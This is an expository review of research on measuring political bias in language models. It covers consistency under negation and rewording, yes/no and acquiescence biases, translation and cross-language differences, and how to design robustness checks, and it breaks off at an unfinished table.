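Comparing people and models directly requires the same respondent to answer both versions of a statement. Ceron and colleagues did this in 2024 with their 239 statements from Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland.

Native speakers wrote a negation of every statement by adding the equivalent of "not". They also wrote a semantic opposite by changing the main verb or, if that didn't work, the key adjective. If neither worked, they made the smallest change that reversed the meaning. The researchers translated everything into English with DeepL, a commercial translation program, and checked a sample of the translations. The models received only the English versions.

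They tested six models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. Six students also marked "agree" or "disagree" for 50 of the statements in four versions: the original, a paraphrase, the negation and the semantic opposite. The researchers compared each respondent's answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of answers match beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

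Here *p*ₒ is the share of statements that got the same answer in both versions, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the respondent agreed with each version. A kappa of 1 means all answers match, and 0 means they match as often as expected by chance. The ideal is 1 for paraphrases and −1 for negations and opposites, where every answer should change.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Semantic opposite |
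|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as the students on paraphrases, but on negations its kappa was about half of theirs (−0.36 compared with −0.69). If a respondent agrees with half the statements in each version, a kappa of −0.36 means they give the same answer to a statement and its negation on 32 percent of pairs, and a kappa of −0.69 means they do so on about 15 percent.

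Kappa can reach −1 only if a respondent agrees with exactly half of the original statements. If someone agrees with 70 percent of the originals and reverses every answer correctly, they agree with 30 percent of the negations. The match rate expected by chance is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and kappa is (0 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = −0.72. With 80 percent agreement, perfect reversal gives a kappa of only −0.47.

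The students may therefore have contradicted themselves less than their score suggests. The same correction could favour the models, since most of them agreed more often than they disagreed on the statements they answered reliably. It is unlikely to help the two smallest models, which handled no more negations and opposites correctly than random answers would.

As in the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, acquiescence could make a model look more left-wing here, because left-wing and centre parties tended to agree with the statements and right-wing parties to disagree. Ceron and colleagues therefore took only the statements on which a model's answers had passed all their tests, and analysed the ones it accepted separately from the ones it rejected. Llama 2 70B's rejections still matched left-wing parties more often than right-wing ones (10 percent compared with 2.5 percent). A general tendency to agree can't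 explain this, because it wouldn't lead a model to reject statements.

### Six rewrites of the same statements

The models in that study are now several generations old. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested the same statements on four newer but small models: Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion. They kept the negations and semantic opposites and added four rewrites that change the grammar without reversing the meaning.

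One rewrite turns an active sentence into a passive one, or the reverse. Another replaces a verb with a longer phrase, so that "request" becomes "make a request for". The other two move the emphasis, as in "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request" and "What the organizers of events should be able to request is a vaccination certificate". A language model wrote these versions and the researchers checked them by hand. Some statements didn't allow every rewrite, and the longer verb phrase worked for only 122 of the 239.

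Each shift in the table is the typical difference, in points on the seven-point scale, between a model's average answer to the original statement and its average answer to the rewritten one. Huang and colleagues derived the shifts by splitting the variation in answers into parts due to content, wording and chance.

| Model | Share of answers with a clear stance | Flip rate, lowest to highest rewrite | Shift after negation | Shift after semantic opposite | Shift after the other four rewrites |
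|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Nearly all | 3.5–27.0% | 1.74 | 2.06 | 0.63–1.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Just over half | 0–19.0% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.53–0.92 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54–68% | 0–23.0% | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.58–0.89 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40–56% | 0–14.3% | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.28–0.60 |

Negations and opposites caused the largest shifts in every model, and the longer verb phrase caused the smallest. The larger shifts can't be due to chance, because two replies to the same prompt typically differed by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and averages of 30 replies vary much less.

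Shifts after negation count as errors only if the researchers first reversed the scores for the negated statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6. Otherwise, a model that correctly moved from 6 to 2 would show a shift of four points. Huang and colleagues don't mention reversing the scores, but their low flip rates and their treatment of larger shifts as worse suggest that they did.

The larger model in each family had lower flip rates, but it also took a clear stance less often, and the flip rate excludes unclear pairs. For Qwen3 14B, at most 56 percent of pairs can be included, so its highest flip rate of 14.3 percent represents no more than 8 percent of all pairs.

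The shifts in scale points include the unclear answers, but they also make a model that stays near neutral look better. A model that answers 6 to both a statement and its negation is four points off, while one that answers 5 to both is two points off. Dividing the shift by the typical difference between a model's answers to two statements helps correct for this. For negation, the result is about 1.0 for both sizes of Gemma and the larger Qwen, and about 0.9 for the smaller Qwen. The larger models were therefore no better at reversing their answers, relative to how much those answers vary.

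Combining two rewrites usually raised flip rates. Combining a negation with a rewrite that begins with "What" raised them to between 29 and 48 percent, where random guessing would give 50 percent. A negation combined with a semantic opposite should restore the original meaning, since "should not be unable to request" amounts to "should be able to request". Gemma 3 4B still flipped on 33 percent of these pairs and Qwen3 14B on 6.5 percent.

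Some flips may not be mistakes. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" can suggest that they should not be able to request something else. The problem of rejecting both "should" and "should not" also applies here. The reversed statements also came from the older collection, so the way each set was written may have contributed to the difference between them.

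Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to find where in the models the rewrites take effect. They ran a model on the original statement and saved its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, but replaced one set of activations, just before the answer, with the saved set. If the answer moved back towards the original, those activations were enough to produce the difference. Replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer had the largest effect, and replacing only one component of a layer had a much smaller one.

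For negations and opposites, the analysis included only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its stance, because the method needs two different answers to compare. The result therefore locates a point at which a correct reversal can be undone, but it doesn't explain why the models failed to reverse their stance in other pairs.

### Disagreeing or just saying "no"

A model that rejects both a statement and its negation may be biased towards disagreeing, or just towards the word "no". An agree-or-disagree questionnaire can't distinguish the two, because the model rejects a statement by giving the negative answer.

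Early tests didn't settle whether models tend to agree or disagree with statements. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models for acquiescence and four other survey biases and found no model that matched the human pattern on all five. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that only 176 of the earlier paper's questions concerned acquiescence and that these used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which can make a "yes" or "no" answer ambiguous.

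Braun worded each of 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish in five ways. For a contract clause, the neutral version asks what kind of clause it is and offers "Valid" or "Void" as answers. A second version asks whether the clause is valid. The other three ask "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, answered every version.

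Braun concluded that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, although he had expected them to imitate human acquiescence. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely said "no" when asked whether it disagreed. In German and Polish, the phrasing changed the answers, but without a consistent pattern.

That conclusion depends on a questionable comparison. If a model answers "no" when asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid, its answer matches the first option in the neutral version, that the clause is valid. Braun instead compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "Void". GPT-4o answered "no" to the "disagree" question 1,476 times, which is 17 percent more than the 1,265 times it chose the second option but fewer than the 2,129 times it chose the first. It therefore said "no"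 less often than a consistent model would have.

The table shows the English counts, out of 3,394 answers per version. If a model's answers didn't depend on the phrasing, the first three numbers in each row would be the same, and the last column would be 50 percent.

| Model | First option, neutral version | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "no" across the last two questions |
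|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 51% |

Four of the five models are well below 50 percent in the last column, whereas a preference for the word "no" should push them above it. Compared with the neutral version, all five answered "yes" too rarely when asked whether they agreed with the proposed description, and "no" too rarely when asked whether they disagreed with it. Both changes are towards disagreeing with the description.

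The neutral version is a doubtful baseline too. On one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether a clause capped a party's liability. In the neutral version, it chose "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, although only half of them contained a cap. When asked whether it agreed that there was a cap, it was right 86 percent of the time. Its apparent move towards disagreement was therefore mostly an improvement in accuracy. Political statements have no correct answers, so a researcher using them couldn't have noticed this.

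A cleaner test varies both the statement and the question. The model sees each statement in its original and negated forms, and for each form it answers "yes" or "no" to two separate questions, "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" A "yes" counts as +1 and a "no" as −1, and the replies are averaged. Let *s* be the model's stance, *a* its tendency to agree with any statement (negative if it tends to disagree), and *w* its preference for the word "yes" (negative if it prefers "no").

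| | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original statement | *s* + *a* + *w* | −*s* − *a* + *w* |
| Negated statement | −*s* + *a* + *w* | *s* − *a* + *w* |

Changing the question reverses the effects of both the stance and the tendency to agree, because "yes" now means disagreement. The preference for a word stays the same in all four cells, so the average of the four cells gives *w*. Subtracting the total of the "disagree" column from the total of the "agree" column and dividing by four gives *a*. Adding the top-left and bottom-right cells, subtracting the other two and dividing by four gives *s*.

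Two hypothetical models show why the second question is necessary. Both have a stance of 0.2, but one tends to disagree (*a* = −0.4) and the other prefers the word "no" (*w* = −0.4).

| Question | Model that tends to disagree | Model that prefers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the original? | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Agree with the negation? | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Disagree with the original? | +0.2 | −0.6 |
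| Disagree with the negation? | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The two models give identical answers to the "agree" questions and differ only on the "disagree" questions. With four averages and three unknowns, one comparison is left over to test the assumptions. If they hold, the top row minus the bottom row should be zero. If it isn't, something else is affecting the answers, such as a tendency to answer "no" whenever a statement contains "not".

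Braun's experiment has no negated statements, so it covers only the top row. Adding that row's two cells cancels the stance and the tendency to agree, which leaves an estimate of *w*. The estimate is about zero for GPT-4o and between +0.2 and +0.3 for the other four, a preference for "yes". The top row alone can't separate *a* from *s*, so the evidence for a tendency to disagree still relies on the doubtful neutral version.

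*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" on logic questions and others strongly favour "no", which also suggests that the direction of the bias varies between models.

The two-by-two design still leaves one ambiguity, because "yes" is both a word and a way of affirming whatever the question asks. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026; a different Huang from the study of rewrites) separates the two by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment covers 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The study follows up a finding in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) that models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action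 and whether they oppose it.

The same inconsistency had different causes in different models. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for affirming or denying. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards either word, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed, which a test using only "yes" and "no" would not have shown.

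Reasoning before answering reduced these effects but did not always remove them. Sonnet 4.5's combined pull fell from 0.91 to about 0.21, and Luna's pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

Huang's results also contradict the assumption of a fixed bias. As with a preference for an option label, the two versions of a question got different answers mainly where the model was nearly undecided, and the difference disappeared where it had a firm view. Huang describes this with a curve in which the wording shifts the model's position by a fixed amount, *m*, before the model chooses:

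*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*) / *c*))

Here *p* is the probability of endorsing the action, *θ* is the model's position on the dilemma, and *c* (Huang's *s*) measures how gradually the answer changes as that position changes.

A model can therefore look free of bias if the questionnaire is full of issues on which it has firm views. Researchers also can't simply subtract the bias measured on one set of statements from the answers to another.

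## Translation and the language of the question

Translation preserves a question's meaning, as reordering or politeness does, but the consequences are wider if it changes the model's answers. The order in which a researcher lists 62 statements doesn't matter to people who use a chatbot. Polish speakers, however, usually ask in Polish, so if the model answers differently in Polish, the difference can affect every conversation they have with it.

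A translation check therefore tests two things: whether the questionnaire gives the same result in both languages, and whether people who speak different languages get different politics from the same product. A shift in the score isn't enough to settle both. It may come from a clumsy translation, which is a fault in the questionnaire, and users may still be getting the same politics. The questionnaire has worked if the score shifts because the model really favours different policies in the two languages. Researchers can average over statement orders, but averaging over languages would hide what users of each language get. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that users can't see the answers given in a language they don't use, so they can't object to a difference or switch products because of it.

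### Four causes of a shift

| Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changes the meaning or strength of a statement | "Should" becomes "must" | A second, independent translation; back-translation; review by native speakers |
| The answer words are not equivalent | "Yes" to a negative question means different things in two languages | Letters that stand for written-out positions; reading the whole reply |
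| The model follows instructions less well in one language | More refusals, or answers that ignore the statement | Factual statements with known answers, in the same format |
| The model learned different political content from texts in that language | Support for a policy in one language and opposition in another | Evidence about the training texts, once the other controls have failed to explain the shift |

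Only the last of these four causes is a difference in expressed opinion. The other three change the score even if the model would take the same side in both languages. The most useful baseline for judging the size of a shift is the difference in scores between two translations into the same language.

### Checking the translation

Levy Yeyati and colleagues first used the official Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, then had the translation program DeepL translate the English test. In Spanish, DeepL worded 55 of the 62 statements differently from the official version. With the official versions, 13 of the shifts between languages were robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few statements. Twelve of these kept their direction and stayed robust with the new translations, so the official translations can't be the main cause of the shifts.

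Their published shifts also show how much the two Spanish versions differ from each other, and how much the two French versions do. The table gives the average size of each difference in compass points, calculated from those shifts for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. It leaves out GPT-3.5 because its shift of 4.8 points to the right in French would dominate the averages.

| Versions compared | Economic axis | Social axis |
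|---|---|---|
| English and official Spanish | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Official Spanish and DeepL Spanish | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| English and official French | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| Official French and DeepL French | 0.57 | 0.29 |

On the economic axis, switching from English to Spanish moved these models no more than switching between the two Spanish translations. On the social axis, changing the language had five to six times the effect of changing the translation. The researchers ran the new translations in separate sessions, so the measured difference between translations also includes ordinary variation between runs.

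The researchers also reworded the English test by translating it into German and back, which moved the economic scores of four of the five models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on the official versions, but this gap disappeared with reworded versions in both languages.

Back-translation is a cheaper check. A translator who hasn't seen the original turns the translation back into the first language, and someone compares the result with the original. This would catch the "müssen" error in the vaccination example. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots whether they are human, a model produced each back-translation in a separate request, and one of the researchers reviewed it.

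Requiring a back-translation to match the original exactly would reject many good translations. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), two programs back-translated 1,770 short phrases, and only 46 and 63 percent came back word for word. A separate model gave 89 percent of the same phrases its top mark for equivalence. Many of the mismatches were synonyms, such as "in favor of" for "supporting". Back-translation can also miss errors, because a good translator may turn an awkward translation into normal English.

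Native speakers can catch such phrases, but they should review the statements before anyone looks at the answers, because a reviewer who knows which statements produced the shift will be tempted to find fault with those. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 Spanish statements in advance and flagged ten for changes in meaning. Those ten accounted for 17 percent of the total movement on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social axis. Leaving them out did not change the direction of any robust shift.

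### Answer words that do not match

Answer labels can change in strength when translated. A common German version of "strongly agree" is "stimme voll und ganz zu", which is closer to "agree completely", so a model with the same view might choose a milder answer in German.

"Yes" and "no" can also mean different things across languages when the question is negative. A Japanese speaker who does not agree would usually answer "Do you not agree?" with "hai" (yes), because it confirms the negative. An English speaker who does not agree could answer either "yes" or "no". Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in six languages. The models judged up to 105 short stories about right and wrong. The researchers interpreted many of the replies in two ways, by applying a fixed rule to the opening "yes" or "no" and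 by having another model judge the whole sentence.

For plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the two readings disagreed on 3.3 percent of replies. For negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", they disagreed on 31.3 percent. The full sentences expressed nearly the same judgments as the models' unrestricted replies, with a typical correlation of 0.94. The models' judgments had mostly stayed the same, but the rule had assigned the wrong meaning to their "yes". This may be one reason Braun, who also used negative questions, found no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

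One remedy is to let each letter stand for a complete position, such as "A: Organizers should be able to request a certificate" and "B: Organizers should not be able to request a certificate". In the experiment by Huang, Lu and Cai, answers in this format had a typical correlation of 0.92 with judgments the models wrote as free sentences. Researchers still need to present the positions in both orders.

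### When a model follows instructions less well

Models give more unusable answers in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. In English, 0.3 to 1.8 percent of answers were unusable, depending on the model, while Persian was the hardest language.

Leaving out unusable answers can exaggerate a shift between languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in the country's four national languages. Mistral said yes to 17 percent in German and 82 percent in Romansh, but it refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions. If those refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would be about 48 percent, which is still 31 points above the German figure but down from a gap of 65.

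A model can also avoid taking sides for a whole run. *Political Biases of ChatGPT in Different Languages* (2024) describes giving GPT-4 a 36-statement test five times in each of four languages. Across one French run and one German run, the model gave 71 neutral answers out of 72. Someone who ran the test only once in French could have concluded that French makes ChatGPT neutral.

A factual control set helps to detect this problem. It uses the same instructions and answer scale, but the statements have known answers, such as "Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain" and the false version with "higher". Suppose the model ignores a statement with probability *g* and then picks a side at random. Its accuracy on facts it knows will be

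accuracy = 1 − *g*/2

and an average political stance of *s* will shrink to (1 − *g*)*s*. If the model gets 98 percent of the facts right in English and 80 percent in Persian, *g* is 0.04 in English and 0.40 in Persian. A stance of 0.50 would then measure 0.48 in English and 0.30 in Persian, although the model's opinion is the same.

Random answers pull a stance towards neutral but can't reverse it on average. Acquiescence could reverse it, so the set needs equal numbers of true and false statements.

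The model also has to know the facts in both languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025) tested models on local knowledge in 31 languages. Even the best models, on the questions they answered correctly in either the local language or English, answered fewer than half correctly in both. With questions that hard, missing knowledge would look like a failure to follow instructions.

The scoring of longer factual answers also needs to be checked. *Found in Translation* (2025) translated answers into English before another model compared them. To see whether translation alone lowered the scores, it also translated English answers into other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals.

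### Political content in the training texts

If a shift remains after these controls, the model may have learned different political content from texts in the two languages. Ruling out other causes doesn't prove this, so researchers also look at what the texts contain.

State media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which covers 118 million state media articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model filtered Russian web text by topic because Russian law suppresses some views, for example on LGBT rights, so what remains online tends to repeat the state's position.

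Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, connect such texts to what models write. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were also more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of places with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues describe this cross-country result as correlational. It comes from one of six studies that together trace the influence to training data.

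Training texts don't explain every difference in expressed opinion. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model was more biased towards Beijing's position on Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the reverse of what the mix of training texts would suggest. The paper speculates that the company may have tuned the model for foreign audiences.

### The Political Compass Test in 14 languages

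Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. The choice of language often shifted the coordinates by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the twenty-point axes.

These figures are standard deviations across languages, so some pairs of languages will differ by more. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.65, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 14 languages would typically be about 2.2 points apart.

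The coordinates shifted about as much in Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian, which have less training text, as in French and German. This counts against a simple version of the instruction-following explanation, in which scores shift more in languages with less training text.

Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models share one set of political ideas across languages, and that translations and differences in token probabilities shift the scores slightly. They call this drift and see no sign of separate cultural reasoning. Their main evidence comes from assigned roles. A model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the chart than to the opposite one in every language.

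This shows that the models interpret political roles in much the same way in each language, but it is weaker evidence of how they answer without a role. A model could give similar answers as a left-wing libertarian in Polish and Swedish, yet oppose abortion more often in Polish when it has no assigned role.

### Polish and Swedish, Spanish and Catalan

Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, looked for this kind of difference. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete "A woman who has an abortion is" in Polish, Swedish and English, and "The independence of Catalonia will be" in Catalan and Spanish. They requested 500 completions of each sentence from each model, and human coders classified them.

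| Completions counted | Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on abortion | Polish | 109 | 161 |
| Liberal on abortion | Swedish | 147 | 213 |
| Liberal on abortion | English | 129 | 448 |
| Against Catalan independence | Catalan | 64 | 14 |
| Against Catalan independence | Spanish | 169 | 84 |

Walker and Timoneda's headline figures are estimates from a statistical model. The estimated probability of a liberal completion from GPT-3.5 is 43.4 percent in Polish and 53.4 percent in Swedish. The raw counts give much lower figures, 21.8 and 29.4 percent, but the gap between the languages is similar, at 7.6 points compared with 10 in the model.

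Walker and Timoneda attribute the differences to training data, because texts in Polish and Swedish come mostly from Poland and Sweden. Public opinion in the two countries differs in the same direction. Notes from Poland (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 36 percent of people in Poland said abortion should be illegal, compared with 4 percent in Sweden. But the researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, and they say they are assuming that it reflects majority opinion in each society.

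The abortion prompts are not exact translations. The Polish one is in the past tense ("who carried out an abortion"), while the Swedish one is in the present and ends with an extra "det" (it), which affects what can follow. The coding also counts neutral completions as "not liberal", so a lower count of liberal completions in Polish doesn't necessarily mean more opposition to abortion. However, GPT-3.5 used words such as "murderer" more often in Polish, which supports the researchers' reading.

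The Catalan comparison is stronger evidence of learned content because the two prompts match almost word for word and there are no answer labels to translate. GPT-3.5 began 20 of its Spanish completions with "Illegal" but none of its Catalan ones. GPT-4 gave 84 Spanish completions that counted as opposition, all of which left the decision to the Spanish government alone, and none of its Catalan completions did. However, many of GPT-4's completions were repeats (276 in Catalan and 357 in Spanish), so they amount to far fewer than 500 independent answers.

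Walker and Timoneda also translated 377 tweets by members of the US Congress with Google Translate and had the models label them on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. For tweets about economics, GPT-4's probability of choosing a left-wing label was 0.69 in Swedish and 0.41 in Polish. The Swedish prompt listed the left-wing labels first and the Polish prompt listed the right-wing ones first, so a preference for early options would produce the same result. The Polish prompt also told the model to mark unbiased tweets with a phrase that wasn't among the listed labels.

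Even without these flaws, the tweet labels would be hard to interpret. They show where the model places someone else's opinion, and a more left-wing judge would presumably rate the same tweet further to the right.

### How far the two findings conflict

The measurements in these two studies are compatible. Debevc and colleagues averaged over dozens of statements, whereas Walker and Timoneda chose issues on which they expected speakers of the languages to disagree. Only one of the Political Compass Test's 43 social statements is about whether abortion should be illegal, so a model that completely reversed its position on abortion between Swedish and Polish, and changed nothing else, would move by only about half a point. Debevc and colleagues call a shift of that size drift, and tiny changes on all 43 social statements could also produce it.

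GPT-3.5 may be a poor guide to later models, because it shifted far to the right in French while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both shifted left. However, Walker and Timoneda found similar gaps in GPT-4, so their result doesn't depend on GPT-3.5 alone.

The two groups disagree about what causes the shifts, and neither study can settle it. Debevc and colleagues did not compare their shifts with public opinion in the countries concerned. Walker and Timoneda did not try a second translation, and they compared only two pairs of languages on completions. If the shifts were unrelated to public opinion, both pairs would still match its direction by chance one time in four.

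A better test is to compare the shifts with survey results across many languages. Amayuelas and colleagues compared model output in 16 languages with the World Values Survey on 11 topics and found no significant match on any topic. With only 16 languages, the test could easily miss a moderate connection. The result is evidence against models closely reproducing each society's opinions, but it doesn't rule out that those opinions influence answers on particular issues such as abortion or Catalan independence.

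### Other studies and current models

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that models express similar opinions across languages. The researchers gave models the 239 voting advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and analysed the six models that passed at least half of the study's robustness tests. Overall, the models' opinions in each of the other languages did not differ significantly from those in English, although the models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian.

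The researchers then trained two models towards the left or the right using only English party manifestos. The answers in all five languages moved by almost the same amount, which suggests that a model's opinions are not separate for each language. The languages are closely related and the models were mostly small, so the result may not extend to languages such as Thai or Arabic, or to larger models.

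Larger models are not always more consistent across languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that in the 14-language study with unusable Persian answers, more pairs of languages differed significantly in larger models. This is likely because the smallest models hardly respond to the statements in any language, so their answers can differ little between languages.

Recent large models vary widely in how consistently they answer across languages. On the Swiss votes, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9 percent of the time and Claude 93.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for Llama and 50.0 percent for Mistral. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 political issues. Changing the language changed a model's stance in 30 cases, and in 36.7 percent of those the model took opposing stances in different languages.

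Open-ended writing may be more sensitive to language than forced choice. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A classifier trained on the texts for and against then scored the responses to the neutral request from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour).

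Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic differences in these placements, and the choice of model for 12 percent. Hardly any of the language effect was a lean to the same side across topics. A language that moved the neutral texts towards one side on immigration could move them towards the other on health care. The systematic differences made up only 12 percent of all the variation. The rest came from differences between texts on the same topic in the same language, mainly because each text had a differently worded prompt.

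The 11 models shared much of the pattern, but they received the same translated prompts, so a badly translated phrase could have affected every model. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much wording matters by comparing synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral texts by 0.163 units on their standardised scale, which is more than half the effect of changing the language (0.284) and larger than the effect of changing the model (0.085).

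Huang, Lu and Cai found the opposite ranking for moral judgments. The same model's judgments in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. Huang and colleagues asked for verdicts and balanced both the wording and the order of the answers, while Amayuelas and colleagues measured the slant of texts that were supposed to be neutral. A chatbot may therefore give much the same verdict when asked in another language, but give a different slant to an article meant to be neutral.

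## Designing a set of checks and analysing the results

A robustness check needs a claim that specifies a quantity, a set of changes and a result that would refute it. An example is "On the 38 statements of the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, the model's match with the Greens exceeds its match with the Nationalists by at least 10 points in every wording tested." The claim "The model leans left however the questions are worded" is too vague, because it leaves open which wordings count and how far the score may move.

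Researchers also have to state whether the claim concerns individual answers or a total, because a total can stay the same while answers change. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, they also changed the voting instruction in five ways, such as replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". Smaller models such as Mistral 7B changed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. Even so, each model stayed about as close to each party as before. This supports a claim about Mistral's overall lean, but not about its position on a particular motion.

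Chen and colleagues count a motion as unstable if the vote changes under any of the rewordings. Adding rewordings can raise the share of unstable motions but not lower it, so a figure based on five rewordings can't be compared with one based on ten.

### Writing the variants and planning the runs

One reworded version of a statement isn't enough, since any effect could come from a peculiarity of that version. Ceron and colleagues had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers checked a sample of 60. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, paraphrased a prompt by having a model translate it through a series of very different languages and back into English. Both methods are quick, but someone still has to read the paraphrases before the model answers them.

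The instruction needs several versions too. Ceron and colleagues wrote 14, tested them, and kept the six that produced the most usable answers. GPT-3.5 took the same side under all six on 82.8 percent of the statements, compared with 35.9 percent for Llama 2 7B. This difference between the models could not be measured with only one instruction.

The plan should include changes that ought to alter the answer as well as changes that ought not to. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) does this by giving a model a medical question and comparing its answers under different assigned roles. Four of the roles are medical professions, which should make no difference, and four are not. In a political questionnaire, negated statements can serve as the changes that ought to alter the answer, because a method that finds no change when a statement is negated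 can't detect changes at all.

The scoring program is worth testing first on three simulated respondents: one that always agrees, one that answers at random, and one that has fixed opinions and correctly reverses its answers to negated statements. If the respondent that always agrees passes the negation check, the program has an error, such as failing to reverse the scores for negated statements.

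A claim about a single statement needs more repeats of each prompt than a claim about a total score across statements. If a model is evenly split on a statement, 30 replies leave a margin of about ±18 percentage points on the share that agree, and 100 replies leave about ±10. For average scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the probability of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, and six times by five ninths. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the test includes.

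Suppose a study tests 38 statements under ten conditions: the original prompt, an exact repeat, and two versions of each of four changes. With 30 replies per prompt, the study needs 38 × 10 × 30 = 11,400 replies. Researchers should collect them in random order. If they run all the English prompts on Monday and all the German ones on Friday, an update to the model on Wednesday will look like an effect of translation into German.

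Researchers should also give each statement an identifier that stays the same in every condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning models, kept the result for each of its 5,000 problems but didn't link the results across conditions, so it couldn't compare the answers problem by problem. That comparison would have required no further runs.

### Changing one thing or everything

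The simplest design starts from a standard prompt and changes one factor at a time. It is easy to explain, and any difference from the repeat baseline has an obvious cause. But it tests each change only with the other factors at their standard settings, so it can miss interactions, where the effect of one change depends on the settings of the other factors.

Suppose a model rates the vaccination statement from 1 to 7 in two languages, after a plain or a polite instruction, with these averages:

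| | Plain instruction | Polite instruction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 | 5.5 |
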